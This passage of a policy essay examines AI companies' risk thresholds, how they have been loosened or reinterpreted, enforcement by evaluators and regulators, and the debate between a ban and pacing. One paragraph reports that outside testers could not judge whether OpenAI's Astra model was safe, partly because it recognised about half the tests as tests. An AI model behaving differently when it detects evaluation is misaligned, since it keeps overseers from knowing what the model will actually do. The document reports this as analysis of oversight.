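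Their method gave less definite results for other risks. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons, although the companies' lower thresholds describe similar dangers. For AI that automates AI research, they propose measuring the usual rate of progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. Companies could start using these measurements now, but no existing body can penalise a company for crossing a common threshold.

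### Have the companies kept their limits?

People often claim that most AI companies have already moved their thresholds. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims in a picture caption that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds, then moved the goalposts as competition grew. The caption gives no source. Its numbers match a count cited by Anterola and colleagues, in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of 12 published safety policies. That count doesn't show whether any company later moved a threshold. If the caption is based on METR's work, as seems likely, the part about moving goalposts came from somewhere else.

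There is better evidence that some companies have loosened their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made policies weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's policy had listed cyberattacks as a danger for which the company had not yet set a threshold, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the category. Daily Sabah reports that in the same revision, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

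A company can also change a limit by reinterpreting it. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that "significantly help" experts make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it acknowledged that, read literally, the threshold already covered this model and many others. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold because the literal reading did not match the danger the company had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may have been right about the danger, but a numerical limit would have been harder to reinterpret.

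Some policies explicitly depend on what competitors do. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global pause on advanced development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead.

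Conditional promises can work. In the repeated game between A and B, each operator complies because the other will stop cooperating if it cheats. But this works only if the cheater loses something it values. If an AI company relaxes its safeguards after a rival does, it adds to the danger for everyone, but the rival may care more about having released its model first. The companies would also need a reliable way to tell who had cheated, which the world lacks, according to the employees' letter.

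Stelling and colleagues warn that the risk companies allow can also rise gradually when they measure their risk against each other's. Suppose A and B take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 10 percent more risk than the other's latest model posed. After ten releases, the permitted risk is 2.6 times its starting level, although neither company has broken its rule. A fixed limit, even an arbitrary one, would prevent this.

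Companies have sometimes accepted real delays to improve security or safeguards. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding that its new Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then told the company that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic postponed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards. It said no incident had prompted the delay.

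These delays show that companies can be cautious despite competition. They are weaker evidence that companies will keep to a shared limit, since each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one.

### What happens to a company that breaks its promise?

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the chief executives of the four biggest AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies then agree on common standards and limits, and that governments also seek agreements with authoritarian states.

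The executives agreed on a direction but not on a numerical limit. OpenAI went further on 30 November, when it said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asked its rivals to promise the same. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI named no threshold, deadline or enforcer. Without an agreed limit, the companies still can't say exactly what would count as cheating.

| Arrangement | Who looks for breaches | What a breach can lead to |
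|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Mostly the company | Bad publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | A critical report |
| White House Accord | Outside evaluators, if companies admit them | Political pressure |
| California's SB 53 | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Large fines or loss of market access |

Embedded evaluators mainly make detection more likely. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them, and METR has spent about 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR reported in November that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, largely because Anthropic was using its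 own AI.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The companies also have trade secrets to protect, and thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised. Even with full access, an evaluator can report a breach but can't impose a penalty.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. According to Amodei, it advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. A company that ignored it would face no legal penalty, though it might face political pressure.

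The EU can impose much larger penalties than California. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. A company with $50 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. Under the earlier condition q × F ≥ g, if the Commission detects half of all breaches, a fine of that size would deter any breach that gains the company less than $750 million. At the same detection rate, a single $1 million fine in California would deter only breaches that gain it less than $500,000.

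The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a company far more than a fine. But it can use these powers only to enforce limits that are already in the law, and exceeding 10^25 operations is legal for a company that fulfils the extra duties. The EU can more easily punish a company for neglecting its risk assessment than for taking too much risk.

### Ban, pace or neither

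Some people think the search for numbers is a mistake because zero is a simpler limit. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and to pause advanced development until federal rules were in place. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off.

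The case for a limit of zero is that everyone measures the risk badly. A regulator that allows some risk has to decide whether each new model is above or below the limit. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can do this reliably, and that companies would end up continuing dangerous work with official approval. If no company may build the next generation of models, the regulator doesn't need to estimate how dangerous those models would be. A company also can't excuse a breach by arguing that its model is only slightly over the limit.

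A limit of zero would require society to give up less in AI than in nuclear power, where it would mean closing the plant. Rodriguez points out that AI companies could stop building more powerful systems while people kept using the existing ones. Society would lose future benefits, including possible medical advances, but keep the benefits it already has.

A ban would still need a numerical limit. As with "Shut it all down", someone has to decide which systems it covers. Inspectors would also need to catch a forbidden model before it was finished, and the obvious way is to limit training computation. Supporters of a ban can reply that their limit could be far stricter, with a wide margin for error, because it wouldn't need to let safe models through. But a stricter limit also increases the temptation to cheat, because a company or state that secretly continued after everyone else had stopped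 could gain an enormous lead.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely if they take enough time. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a lot by studying today's models. He also thinks that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a fairly fast one would give up little strategic advantage. If so, there would be little to gain by cheating on a moderate limit, which makes it easier to enforce than a ban.

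Others support pacing as insurance. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress argue that the United States should now prepare the means to slow down, choosing policies that would do little harm if the danger were exaggerated. In *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun), Lambert doubts that anyone can measure where the frontier of AI is, but still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

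Critics who want more restraint doubt that Amodei's version would achieve much. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that the plan would not stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the proposals, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported contained none of them.

Opponents of both approaches suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the September proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were using regulation to hold back competitors. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, the analyst Zhang Xiaorong similarly says that American companies want to turn a temporary lead into a lasting barrier. Slowing down could also be expensive, as Axios estimates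 that about 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

The accusation about motives gives some reason to care who chooses the limit. A 60-day wait is a bigger burden for a new company with little money than for Anthropic, and the experts in the OECD survey strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone. But even if the accusation is true, a limit could still reduce risk. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers also benefit from some of the safety rules they follow, which is one reason they follow them.

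The governments that would have to enforce a worldwide limit have shown little interest in slowing down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump rejected the idea in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

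Amodei expects countries to agree most easily on banning a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, the Los Angeles Times reports. He expects agreement on testing models before release to be harder, and agreement on a speed limit for self-improvement to be harder still. This ranking fits Schelling's argument that rivals agree more easily on differences of kind than on differences of degree. It also fits the theory of enforcement, because a country gives up much less by renouncing biological weapons than by slowing its most valuable industry.
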